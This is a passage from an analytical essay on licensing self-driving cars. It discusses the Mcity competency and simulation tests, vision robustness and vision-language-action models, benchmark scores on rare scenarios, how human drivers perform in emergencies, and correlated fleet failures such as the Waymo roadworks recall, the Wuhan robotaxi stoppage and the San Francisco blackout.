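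His scenarios go well beyond a normal driving test and include temporary roadworks, cars coming the wrong way, sensors degraded by rain or snow, and a police officer whose signals contradict the traffic lights. The trial meets Koopman's objection more directly than a provisional licence does, because it compares how people and machines cope with some odd situations, so the examiner no longer has to assume that the driver can.

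It is hard to generalize from those scenarios to others. A drug trial enrols patients who resemble the people who will later take the drug, so the results apply to those people with a known margin of error. To do the same for driving, a regulator would need a representative sample of the strange things that happen on roads, and no list of them exists to sample from. Once the scenarios became known, developers could also train for them.

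Many trials are also necessary. By the same arithmetic as in ISO 21448's braking example, a car that completed 300 independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1 per cent in such situations. An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people fail 2 per cent of the time in each of 100 scenarios, while a car always succeeds in 98 of them and always fails in the other two. Both have the same average, but the car has two situations it cannot handle at all. A regulator would therefore have to set a minimum score for each scenario as well as an overall one.

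Drug regulation also relies less purely on results than the proposal suggests. Regulators require laboratory studies before a company may test a drug on people, and they inspect the factories where it is made. Those checks on how the company works are close to what Koopman has in mind, so the proposal would answer him better if it included them.

### The Mcity driver's test

In *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*, Krisher (2024) reports that Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, has called for a national driving test for them. It would check, for example, whether a car can turn left across traffic without a green arrow and whether it yields to a small pedestrian. Liu said its purpose, like that of the human test, would be to keep incompetent drivers off the road, and acknowledged that no test could prevent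 every crash.

After two fatal crashes in 2018, Mcity (2019) outlined an independent test-track assessment. By November 2023, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023), researchers had begun a two-part assessment of a May Mobility shuttle, and they called the first part a "Driver's License Test". Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same name in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, but by October 2026 the team had changed it to "Behavioral Competency Test". The new name is more modest and more accurate because the test measures competence and does not grant a licence.

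That first part covers familiar situations. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 14 competencies for driving in a city in fair weather. These include handling cars that cut in, vehicles that drift over from the oncoming lane, pedestrians on and off crosswalks, roundabouts and traffic lights. Together, the 14 represent crash types that made up 63.3 per cent of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021.

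Each competency has between 33 and 99 test cases, 783 in all. Two numbers define a cut-in case: the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move over. The researchers fitted the range of cases to 11,701 recorded cut-ins and graded each case by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. High-risk cases call for braking as hard as the hardest 1 per cent in the human data. They left out cases that need almost no reaction and those in which no driver could avoid the crash. They ran every case three times, and a single collision meant that the car lacked that competency. A car must have every competency to pass the test.

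Since nobody can test every combination of gap and speed, the researchers need a way to reason from the cases they ran to the ones they did not. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. If c stands for a case and δ(c) for its risk, the pass covers a neighbourhood of radius γ(c) = 1/δ(c), so an easy case covers a wide area and a hard case a small one. After the car has passed n cases, the confidence that it has the competency is

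Conf(n) = 1 − ∫ p(A | c, passes) q(c) dc

where p is the probability of a collision in case c given the passes so far, and q is a weighting that counts easier cases more heavily. Testers choose enough cases to reach a target, which was 95 per cent in this study.

This argument from tested to untested situations is more explicit than any a human examiner makes, but it covers only other values of the same few numbers. Passing every cut-in test is no evidence that a car can handle a cut-in by a lorry that is shedding its load. The assumption about neighbouring cases is also doubtful for complex software. The team itself found that the tested software got stuck in a small roundabout when another car edged in, but only if the two cars were in one particular position relative to each other. The software stopped without crashing, so the competency test would not have counted this as a failure, but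 it shows that a slight change in position can produce very different behaviour.

The researchers found that fault in the second part of the assessment, the Driving Intelligence Test. Here the software drives laps of a simulated Mcity among simulated human drivers who sometimes make mistakes, for instance by failing to notice a nearby car. The researchers tuned these mistakes until the simulated people crashed about as often as real drivers in Michigan, 2.93 against 3.00 times per million miles. Since crashes are so rare, they then made the other drivers err far more often at critical moments and corrected for this afterwards. The estimated crash rate is

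P(A) ≈ (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) P(A | xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x)/q(x)

where xᵢ is what happened around the car on lap i, P(x) is how likely that would be in normal traffic, and q(x) is how likely it was in the test. If the simulation makes a driver run a red light a thousand times more often than people do, a crash that results counts for a thousandth.

Liu and colleagues used this procedure to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system popular with researchers. It passed 6 of the 14 competencies and therefore failed the test. (The 2025 version of the study has both six and eight as the number of passes, but the 2026 results list six passes and eight failures.) It handled every traffic light correctly and hit nobody on a crosswalk, though it often waited there for several seconds after the pedestrian had gone. But it had a collision in 79 per cent of runs in which someone crossed the road away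 from a crosswalk. In the Driving Intelligence Test it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as human drivers.

Autoware's caution at crosswalks shows why judgement is hard to test. A mature driver slows down because something seems wrong, but Autoware drove slowly where it was already safe and crashed where it needed to be careful. When it had right of way and another driver was obviously not going to stop, it also tended not to give way until that driver was in its path. The Driving Intelligence Test revealed this habit in unscripted situations, so it measures part of what Koopman means by making allowances for others.

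It measures that part only among familiar kinds of road users. The simulated town has careless drivers but no flooded streets or flying mattresses. In the Autoware tests, the researchers also bypassed the perception software and gave the system the location of every object, yet it still did badly. They list the bypass as a limitation and expect to add simulated sensor data. This limitation is serious for the debate about training data, because much of the harm from gaps in the data comes from failures to recognize objects.

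Commercial systems have taken parts of the assessment, but the published results are limited. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a system that needs a human supervisor, used its own sensors on the test track and passed all ten cases. Five involved a car turning left across its path and five a dummy child crossing the road, all at about 20 miles per hour. The team presents this as showing that the method works on a real track, and ten cases would not support a stronger claim. In *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, an opinion piece in The Hill, Liu and Greg McGuire, Mcity's managing director, write that a range of commercial systems have taken the licensing part, which by then had roughly 50 tests. They say the testers found several deficiencies that developers needed to correct, but they name no company and give no scores.

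Liu and his colleagues respond to Koopman's emphasis on the unexpected by citing Abdel-Aty and Ding, who found that more than 90 per cent of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If so, a test of ordinary competence addresses most crashes, and a car that can't handle a pedestrian in good weather should fail even if it can handle a mattress in the road. But the share of crashes that involve something unusual depends on where the companies chose to drive, and a count of crashes weights a scraped bumper and a death equally.

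The larger disagreement is over whether to examine a car's software and how it was developed. Mcity's testers treat every vehicle as a black box, which lets them assess all manufacturers in the same way and protects trade secrets. Koopman thinks testing alone cannot establish that software is safe, so in his view a tester who never sees how the developers worked lacks the closest thing a machine has to a birth certificate. A regulator could reasonably ask for both, using the Mcity assessment to reject cars like the one running Autoware and an engineering audit to decide how much to trust those that pass.

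## Common sense and coping with the unfamiliar

Koopman's objection to driving tests assumes that nearly all sixteen-year-olds have a minimum of judgement that no examiner measures. This judgement is usually called common sense, and some critics have held that machines lack it. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?* (The Gradient, 2021), Steve Shwartz, who began his career in AI research, pointed out that driving schools don't teach people what to do about every deer, flood or icy hill, so drivers work it out themselves. A driver who sees a ball roll into the street, for example, looks out for a child running after it. Shwartz argued that nobody knew how to build common sense into a computer, so developers had to anticipate every situation and either write code for it or supply training examples.

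Step 3 of the licensing argument would fail if complete training data were the only substitute for common sense. But "common sense" covers at least three abilities: recognizing things that look unusual, predicting from general knowledge what they will do, and noticing when a situation makes no sense, so as to slow down. Machines have made very uneven progress on these abilities, and people are not equally good at all of them either.

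### Recognizing things in unfamiliar conditions

Early evidence strongly suggested that people handle unfamiliar images better than neural networks do. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed the same degraded photographs to both, and people did much better than the networks as the images got worse. Training a network on one kind of visual noise made it better than people at that kind, but it still failed on other kinds, even ones that people see as similar. Anyone certifying such a network would have had good reason to ask for training data on every kind of noise.

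By 2021, Geirhos and colleagues had found that the best networks, which were trained on far more images, matched or beat people on most of these tests. The reason was unclear, but pictures collected from the web include plenty of blurred and noisy ones, so the networks may have been trained on similar images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to rule this out with six artificial distortions that hardly ever occur online. One replaces each small tile of a photograph with a different picture of a similar colour, and another covers the object with circles, squares and stars. They tested 58 models and 19 people, who saw each image for two and a half seconds and then chose among 16 categories such as dog, boat and chair.

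The best model did far better than the best person on the three distortions that hide parts of the object or change its brightness. They were roughly level on the other three, although people beat every model at the strongest setting of one. Learned vision can therefore now work in conditions the system has not practised. Practice still helped a great deal, even for a model that generalizes well. One large model recognized 24.6 per cent of the objects covered in stickers, and 67.4 per cent after training on images with the same distortions.

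People and models also failed on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

κ = (o − e)/(1 − e)

where o is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how accurate each of them is. Two observers who are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent of images by chance. If they actually agreed on 87 per cent, κ would be about 0.28. Between people and models it ranged from 0 to 0.4, much as in 2021. The models had become more accurate without becoming more like people.

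None of this took place on a road, and naming the one object in a photograph is easier than finding a mattress in traffic. But on roads, too, software has made mistakes that no person would make. Shwartz recalls the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. A human driver might well have missed her in the dark, but would have been very unlikely to mistake her for a vehicle.

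### Predicting what happens next

A driver who knows little about parades can still see a crowd in the road and decide to wait. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used this example in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* to argue that people reason when they lack data, while the driving systems of the time were "just memorizing things".

Developers have since tried to give their systems knowledge from sources other than driving. They start with a vision-language model, a network trained on enormous numbers of images and texts, and train it further on recorded drives until it can produce a path for the car. Engineers call the result a vision-language-action model. If it has learned about parades from news photographs, it may not need many parades in its driving data.

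The general knowledge in early vision-language models included little about driving. *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 of these models on theory questions from 15 countries. The best, GPT-4o, scored 54 per cent on multiple-choice questions with a single right answer, while a British learner needs 86 per cent to pass. Those models are now old, and traffic rules are among the easier things to teach because they are written down.

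Predicting consequences is harder. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a system from the chip maker Nvidia that first writes a short explanation of what it should do and why, such as that it is slowing because two cars reached the junction first. A second network then uses the camera images and the explanation to plan a path for the next six seconds or so. Nvidia trained the system on 700,000 video segments with such explanations. It left the road in 11 per cent of 75 difficult simulated scenarios, compared with 17 per cent for a version trained on the same segments without explanations. It came too close to another road user in 3 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the other version, a difference well within the margin of error. The other road users only repeated their recorded movements, so the test could not show whether the system would predict their reactions to it.

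A sensible explanation doesn't guarantee sensible driving. When Nvidia rewarded the system only for good explanations, as graded by another AI model, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the score for how well the explanations matched the car's movements fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for that match raised the score to 0.85.

The explanations can also be wrong. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, cite research in which fewer than half of a driving model's explanations matched the scene. In one of their own examples, a later Nvidia model, Alpamayo 1.5, reasoned that it should change lanes where there was no lane to change into, and then left the recorded path. They therefore varied how much the explanation influences the path. The model builds its path in several small steps, and they replaced each step with

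v = v₀ + w(v₁ − v₀)

where v₀ is the step the model would take without the explanation and v₁ the step it would take with it. Setting w to 0 ignores the explanation, and setting it to 1 leaves the model as Nvidia designed it.

Of 300 simulated scenes, the model passed 243 when it ignored its explanations, 252 when it followed them, and 262 when a small additional program chose w at each step, which still left 38 failures. At-fault collisions fell from 21 to 13 and then to 7. Each scene ran only once, so part of the improvement may be luck, but the explanations seem to help the car avoid collisions, and to help more when it doesn't always follow them fully.

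General knowledge can also improve the training data. Waymo's simulator produces artificial camera and lidar recordings of events such as a tornado or a flooded street with floating furniture (Waymo, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the simulator builds on a model trained on a vast range of ordinary video, so it can simulate an elephant on the road even though no Waymo car has encountered one. Someone still has to think of the event first, and Waymo has no recording of a real elephant to compare with the simulated one.

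### Scores on rare scenarios

The most widely used public test of rare events also comes from Waymo. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is drawn from a search for unusual scenes in millions of miles of driving records. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, automatic filters kept about 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of that, or 0.03 per cent of the total. The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. They include cyclists losing control, people directing traffic around roadworks, and debris, a category that covers animals, furniture and flooded roads. Developers may train on 2,037 segments and check their progress on another 479. Waymo keeps the outcomes of the other 1,505 secret for the final test.

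For each scene, human experts rate three possible paths for the next five seconds. A path starts with ten points and typically loses two for each problem of safety, legality or slow reaction, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's path earns the rating s of an expert-rated path if it stays close to it, and less if it strays:

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the distance from the rated path, as a multiple of the permitted distance. After three seconds at normal speed, the permitted distance is one metre to the side or four metres ahead or behind. A path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 would score 6.3. The final score is based on the best match among the three rated paths and averages the results at three and five seconds. The minimum is 4, even for a model that turns right where every rated path turns left.

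Four of the systems tested on these scenes show how quickly scores have risen. *Poutine* (2025), which won Waymo's 2025 competition, is a vision-language model further trained on only 94 hours of driving. *MindVLA-U1* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines language and driving in a single network that also keeps a compressed memory of earlier moments. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) has no language model. It proposes 64 paths, examines the parts of the camera images that each path would cross, and picks the path with the best predicted score. Seo and Joa entered Alpamayo 1.5 with their adjustable explanations.

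| System | Secret test | Validation scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's simple baseline | 7.53 | – |
| *Poutine* | 7.99 | 8.12 (before its last stage of training) |
| MindVLA-U1, from Huang and colleagues | 7.87 | 8.20 |
| GGDriver, from Sun and colleagues | 8.11 | – |
| Alpamayo 1.5, from Seo and Joa | 8.14 | 8.30 (358 scenes) |
| The drive that Waymo recorded | – | 8.13 |

The validation scores give only limited support to Huang and colleagues' conclusion that their system surpasses experienced human drivers. Xu and colleagues state that the recordings mix manual with autonomous driving, so Waymo's own software may have driven some of the "human" paths. Nobody tested a group of human drivers on the same scenes. Huang and colleagues also used the score itself as the reward in the last stage of training, and Waymo has published the experts' ratings only for the validation scenes. Their system's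 score fell to 7.87 on the secret test, which they attribute to a larger share of scenes that require the driver to stop urgently or give way. Those are the scenes where a driver most needs judgement.

A model can also average 8 while producing many bad plans. After the last stage of training, 27 per cent of MindVLA-U1's paths were not within the permitted distance of any rated path. The test makes one part of the task easier, because Xu and colleagues told the raters to choose a moment when the vehicle had already begun to respond to the problem, and the model receives the vehicle's recent speed and position. A model could partly continue a manoeuvre that another driver had started, as the blind model on NAVSIM kept braking when the car was already braking.

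The close scores of GGDriver and Alpamayo 1.5 are hard to interpret because only Alpamayo writes out its reasoning. Perhaps a network can predict consequences without putting them into words, as people do when they duck, or perhaps most of these scenes need less common sense than their rarity suggests. GGDriver scored highest at roadworks, with 8.77, although one of the driverless cars in Marcus's essay got stuck in wet concrete. It scored lowest with cyclists, at 7.85.

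Other measures have similar limits. NVIDIA reports that a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, came within an average of 0.91 metres of the recorded path over 6.4 seconds in 1,434 challenging samples. But that figure counts the best of six attempts, while a car can make only one. A more useful test would let the model drive, so that its mistakes affect what happens next. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announces a public competition of this kind, which measures how long a system can drive in simulation without causing an incident.

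### Noticing that something is wrong

Common sense also includes knowing when you don't understand. A person who sees flashing lights and a crowd but can't tell what has happened will usually slow down first and work it out afterwards.

Engineers have several ways to give a machine something similar. They can train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning. They can also compare a network's internal description of a new image with those of the training images, and raise an alarm if it is far from all of them. Both methods require a threshold, which is hard to choose when the events are rare. Suppose that 0.03 per cent of moments are truly unusual, roughly the share of miles that Xu and colleagues kept, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of them while raising a false alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary moments. Both detector rates are invented, and generous. By Bayes's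 rule, only about 3 per cent of the alarms would be real.

A car that stopped at every alarm would endanger everyone behind it. The response has to be mild enough to repeat many times a day, such as easing off slightly and leaving a larger gap, with a full stop only if the signs get worse. Human drivers do this without thinking, but a car's developers have to design the response, and they can test it on thousands of recorded scenes before anyone is at risk.

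Some dangerous scenes would not trigger such a detector. A car with a mattress on its roof looks much like other cars with things on their roofs, so nothing in the image is far from the training data. The danger is that the mattress could fall off.

When the software can't decide, a driverless car can also ask a person in a control room. Marcus, writing in 2023, stressed that every self-driving vehicle on public roads then had either a safety driver or someone watching remotely who could help. This gives the car access to human common sense, but only if it recognises when to ask, has a connection, and can wait for an answer. Marcus describes ten cars that lost contact with their control centre and stopped in the middle of a busy street. Remote help suits a confusing road closure, where a half-minute delay does little harm, but it is too slow for hazards that require an immediate reaction,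 such as a mattress already in the air.

### People in sudden emergencies

Comparisons between people and machines are often made without checking how well people perform. Marcus and Shwartz both give examples of what a sensible driver would do, but neither cites evidence of what drivers actually do. In studies of sudden emergencies, drivers perform much worse than these examples suggest.

Drivers react more slowly when they are surprised. In a 2000 review of the research, Marc Green estimated that drivers take about 0.7 seconds to start braking when they expect the signal, 1.25 seconds when the signal is ordinary but unexpected, such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds when something suddenly enters their path. Their first response is also often wrong. In a simulator study published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 2003, a rear tyre lost its tread at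 highway speed. When the failure came without warning, 55 per cent of drivers lost control, compared with 20 per cent when they knew it was coming. The rates depended heavily on how stable the simulated car was, so they don't apply to every vehicle, but most of those who lost control without warning evidently could have kept it if they had expected the failure.

The evidence on skids is less direct. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to slide away from the direction the driver is steering. NHTSA made the system compulsory in 2007 and estimated that it would prevent 34 per cent of single-vehicle crashes in cars and 59 per cent in sport utility vehicles. If most drivers could recover from a skid on their own, the system would prevent far fewer crashes.

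The closest data to the mattress case are on road debris. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, estimated in 2016 that debris had contributed to more than 200,000 crashes over four years, in which about 500 people died. In about 37 per cent of the deaths, the driver had swerved to avoid the object. Crash records leave out drivers who steered around debris safely, so they don't show how often drivers succeed. They do show that the instinct to swerve sometimes kills people who could have driven over the object.

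All of these emergencies leave the driver a second or two to react. The examples that critics of automated vehicles prefer, such as a parade, a flooded road or a ball that rolls out ahead of a child, unfold more slowly. People probably handle those well, but the evidence is thin because a driver who sees trouble coming and drops back leaves no crash to study.

The licensing argument is safer if it assumes only that people usually manage rare events when there is time to slow down, often fail when there isn't, and fail in familiar ways, such as braking late, swerving too far or freezing. Road engineers build wide shoulders and crash barriers to allow for these mistakes, and other drivers leave a gap. This is enough to justify licensing people, but it supports automated vehicles less because their mistakes are less familiar, as the low error consistency in Li and colleagues' experiment suggests.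 Developers can't rely on society's long experience of how people fail, so they have to find out how their own systems fail.

### The loose mattress, for a person and a machine

Suppose a car is travelling at 65 miles per hour, two seconds (about 58 metres) behind the one with the mattress. A human driver who notices a corner of the mattress flapping doesn't need to have seen this before to recognise the danger. Anyone who has carried a sheet of cardboard on a windy day knows that the air can catch it and pull it away. The driver drops back or changes lanes, and has plenty of room when the mattress comes off.

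A driver who notices nothing until the mattress is lying on the road is much worse off. If the surprised driver takes 1.5 seconds to brake, the car covers 44 metres in that time. If it then slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road, it reaches the mattress at about 57 miles per hour. Driving straight over it is then usually best, but the figures for debris suggest that some drivers swerve.

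A machine has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Nvidia measured a delay of 99 milliseconds between camera input and planned path in Alpamayo-R1. If such a system recognized the danger as soon as the mattress landed and braked equally hard, the car would reach the mattress at about 19 miles per hour. The system would also have to account for the car behind, which might not stop as quickly, so it might brake less and drive over the mattress. The machine has a large advantage in the last two seconds if it recognizes the mattress as something solid but soft and doesn't keep reclassifying it, as Uber's software did with the pedestrian.

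Before the load falls, the human driver probably has the advantage. The machine would have to tell the load apart from the car, recognize that the moving corner matters, and determine that it should leave more space before anything goes wrong. A vision-language-action model may well have learned from online videos that badly tied mattresses fall off cars, but it can still fail to use that knowledge. It may not attend to the flapping corner, or it may write a correct warning and then plan a path that doesn't account for it. It may also mistake secure loads for loose ones and brake for a well-tied kayak.

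An assessor could run the scene with loads the developer didn't know about in advance, some secure and some loose, and check whether the car leaves more space behind the loose ones. This test could replace counting mattresses in the training data.

### Sixteen years of other experience

By the first driving lesson, a sixteen-year-old has already been learning for about 82,000 hours, assuming 14 waking hours a day. That happens to be close to the 80,000 hours of driving data behind Alpamayo-R1. Critics often overlook this earlier learning when they contrast the few dozen hours in which a teenager learns to drive with the millions of miles that a machine needs. Their comparison therefore makes people look like exceptionally good learners, and suggests that machines need complete data because they generalize so badly.

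A teenager learning to drive has spent very little time driving, but much of their other experience is relevant. Children learn that unsupported things fall, that soft things hurt less than hard ones, and that a person looking at a phone may step off the kerb. They also spend many hours in the back seat. If this is what lets a new driver cope with a loose mattress, then step 1 of the licensing argument is true but misleading, because the learner has never met this event on the road but has met most of its elements elsewhere. That earlier experience is a large training set of another kind, and the 50 hours of practice that California requires only teach the learner to apply it to a car.

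This explanation counts against the demand for complete driving data, because it means that a driver can get much of what is needed for rare events from experience that has nothing to do with driving and that nobody has inspected. Developers now imitate this when they start from pretrained models. Poutine's 94 hours of driving are not many more than a Californian teenager's 50, and GGDriver learned from about 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes, starting with a vision network already trained on other images. Pretraining may even be better than childhood in one respect, because people film and share what is unusual, and the web probably contains more footage of flying mattresses than any teenager has seen.

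There are good reasons to doubt that pretraining on video is equivalent to a child's experience. A child watches things fall, but also drops them, pushes them, gets hurt and tries again. This teaches the child what would happen if they acted differently, which a video can't show directly. Humans may also be born with some of the necessary expectations, in which case even 82,000 hours understates what they start with. Pretraining also hasn't made driving data unnecessary. When Nvidia increased the training data for a small version of its model from 100,000 to 2 million video segments, the model's predictions kept improving.

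If the argument is right, an assessor's work is also harder. If much of a car's information about mattresses comes from web images and text, even a thorough inspection of its driving data won't reveal it, and the pretraining data is far too large for anyone to list the situations it covers. It also becomes difficult to test the system on a scene that is certainly new to it, which is why Li and colleagues had to invent artificial distortions.

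Examiners can rely on long experience of what people learn in an ordinary childhood, but no comparable record exists for any method of pretraining. Teenagers also have different childhoods, so what one failed to learn, another probably did, whereas every car in a fleet may start from the same pretrained model and so have the same gaps.

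## Correlated failure across a fleet

An examiner who passes someone with a dangerous gap in their judgement adds one bad driver to the road, but a regulator who approves software with the same gap allows it into every car that runs that version. Many vehicles can then fail from one shared cause, which is called correlated failure. This possibility counts against step 3 of the licensing argument even if the software drives as well as the average person, because licensing works partly by spreading risk over many different drivers.

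### Four drivers or four thousand cars

Suppose that 4,000 people get a licence, and that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a particular blind spot, such as not realizing that a mattress on a car roof can come loose. If these chances are independent, the average number of drivers with the blind spot is

Np = 4,000 × 0.001 = 4

and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically strays from that average, is √(Np(1 − p)), or about 2. Only about 3 in every 1,000 groups of this size would include more than ten such drivers.

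Now suppose that 4,000 cars run the same software, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of the same blind spot. The average number of affected cars is still 4, but either no car has the blind spot or all 4,000 do. The standard deviation is N√(p(1 − p)), or about 126.

A licensing authority can rely on a crude test partly because its mistakes average out. Suppose one in 1,000 of the learners it passes has a particular blind spot. The authority doesn't know which ones, but the total hardly changes from year to year, so insurers, road engineers and hospitals can plan for it. A regulator who approves a single software version for a fleet gets no such averaging, because either every vehicle has the blind spot or none does. If the software also has a one in 1,000 chance of having it, the fleet will most likely be free of it, but otherwise the blind spot will be a thousand times as common as among human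 drivers.

Many causes of failure fall between these extremes. Reliability engineers describe them with the common-cause or beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in 1975 for the back-up systems of nuclear plants. If Q is the probability that a component fails, the model splits it into two parts,

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

where β is the share of failures whose cause disables all the similar components together. Take two pumps, either of which can cool a reactor, and let each fail 1 time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in a million. If β is 0.1, a common cause disables both 1 time in 10,000, so a double failure is about 100 times as likely. Adding a third pump of the same type would hardly help.

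In the example of 4,000 vehicles, the average stays at 4 whatever the value of β, but the spread changes a great deal:

| β | Standard deviation | Chance that a common cause affects the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | none |
| 0.01 | 13 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 126 | 1 in 1,000 |

β is close to 0 for a burst tyre or mud on a camera, and close to 1 for a gap in what the software learned.

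The model's assumption that a common cause disables everything at once fits vehicles badly, because a blind spot for mattresses does no harm until a car meets one. If, hypothetically, each car met a loose mattress once every ten years, a fleet of 4,000 would meet about 400 a year, or roughly one a day. The crashes would look like separate accidents, and the developer could act after the first few. But when cars share a network connection or react in the same way to the same event, they can all fail within minutes.

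### Roadworks on the freeway

In June 2026 Waymo recalled its cars over a shared latent flaw, one present in every copy but hidden until circumstances expose it. According to the company's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could in some circumstances enter freeway roadworks and drive through at speed. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway driving, and Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of them had the defect.

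On 11 April, one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks, and on 19 April there were five such cases. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The report attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the roadworks, or both.

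If the cars' mistakes had been independent, seven in one day would have been very unlikely. Human drivers misread cones too, but the next driver usually reads them correctly. Another car running the same software is likely to repeat the mistake in a similar situation.

The recall also shows how hard it is to tell whether a flaw has been fixed. The April measures dealt with closed ramps, but a month later cars got into roadworks by another route. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and updated all the cars between 16 and 29 June. More examples of roadworks in the training data might have helped with recognition, but a car that recognizes two hazards can still prioritize the wrong one.

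### The stoppage in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Wuhan police began to receive reports that driverless taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system failure" and that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. The doors opened, but some passengers didn't dare to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

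The most likely cause is the failure of a shared service. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger stuck on an elevated ring road who, after half an hour, heard an automated message about a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the link between the cars and Baidu's central systems had probably failed, rather than the driving software. Nobody was injured, although videos appeared to show other vehicles running into the back of stopped cars. Baidu had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so Zhu's explanation remains unconfirmed.

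If Zhu is right, every one of those cars could have passed a demanding road test that morning, and no amount of traffic data would have prevented the stoppage, because the weakness lay in how the cars responded to losing their connection. A draft national standard in China would require a car to handle a lost connection or failed remote help with its own on-board systems, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Human taxi drivers can already cope with losing contact with their dispatcher, and pull over if they need to.

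Mass stoppages also complicate UL's example of unforecast snow, in which the developer argues that an occasional car stopped in its lane is an acceptable risk. Snow falls on the whole city, so a single snowfall could stop every fleet car on the road. A safety case that calculates the danger of one stopped car and multiplies it by the number of stops will leave out the added danger of a hundred cars stopping at once.

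### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars can treat a junction with dead lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before crossing.

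The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But from about 5 p.m. they sent far more requests than usual, and some waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, though some had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself.

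The cars all reacted in the same way to one outside event and overloaded a service they shared. A small model with invented numbers shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose each of 800 cars normally asks for help once every four hours, and each request takes one minute to answer. Six workers can answer 360 requests an hour and receive 200, so hardly any car waits. If a blackout makes each moving car ask once an hour, the queue grows until about 440 cars are waiting, each for more than an hour. Any company that hires just enough staff for ordinary demand is relying on its cars not to need help at the same time.

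Philip Koopman made a similar diagnosis in Fortune (2025), calling the episode an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software failure in the cars. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult in a system that handles each car independently.

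The city's account is harsher than the company's. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, their quickest way of getting a car moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline.

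The city concedes that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from the blackout's, and Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the dead traffic lights. Both could be right about the traffic. The delayed ambulance is harder to blame on the blackout, because the record shows which vehicle stopped it.

### One test and one repair for every copy

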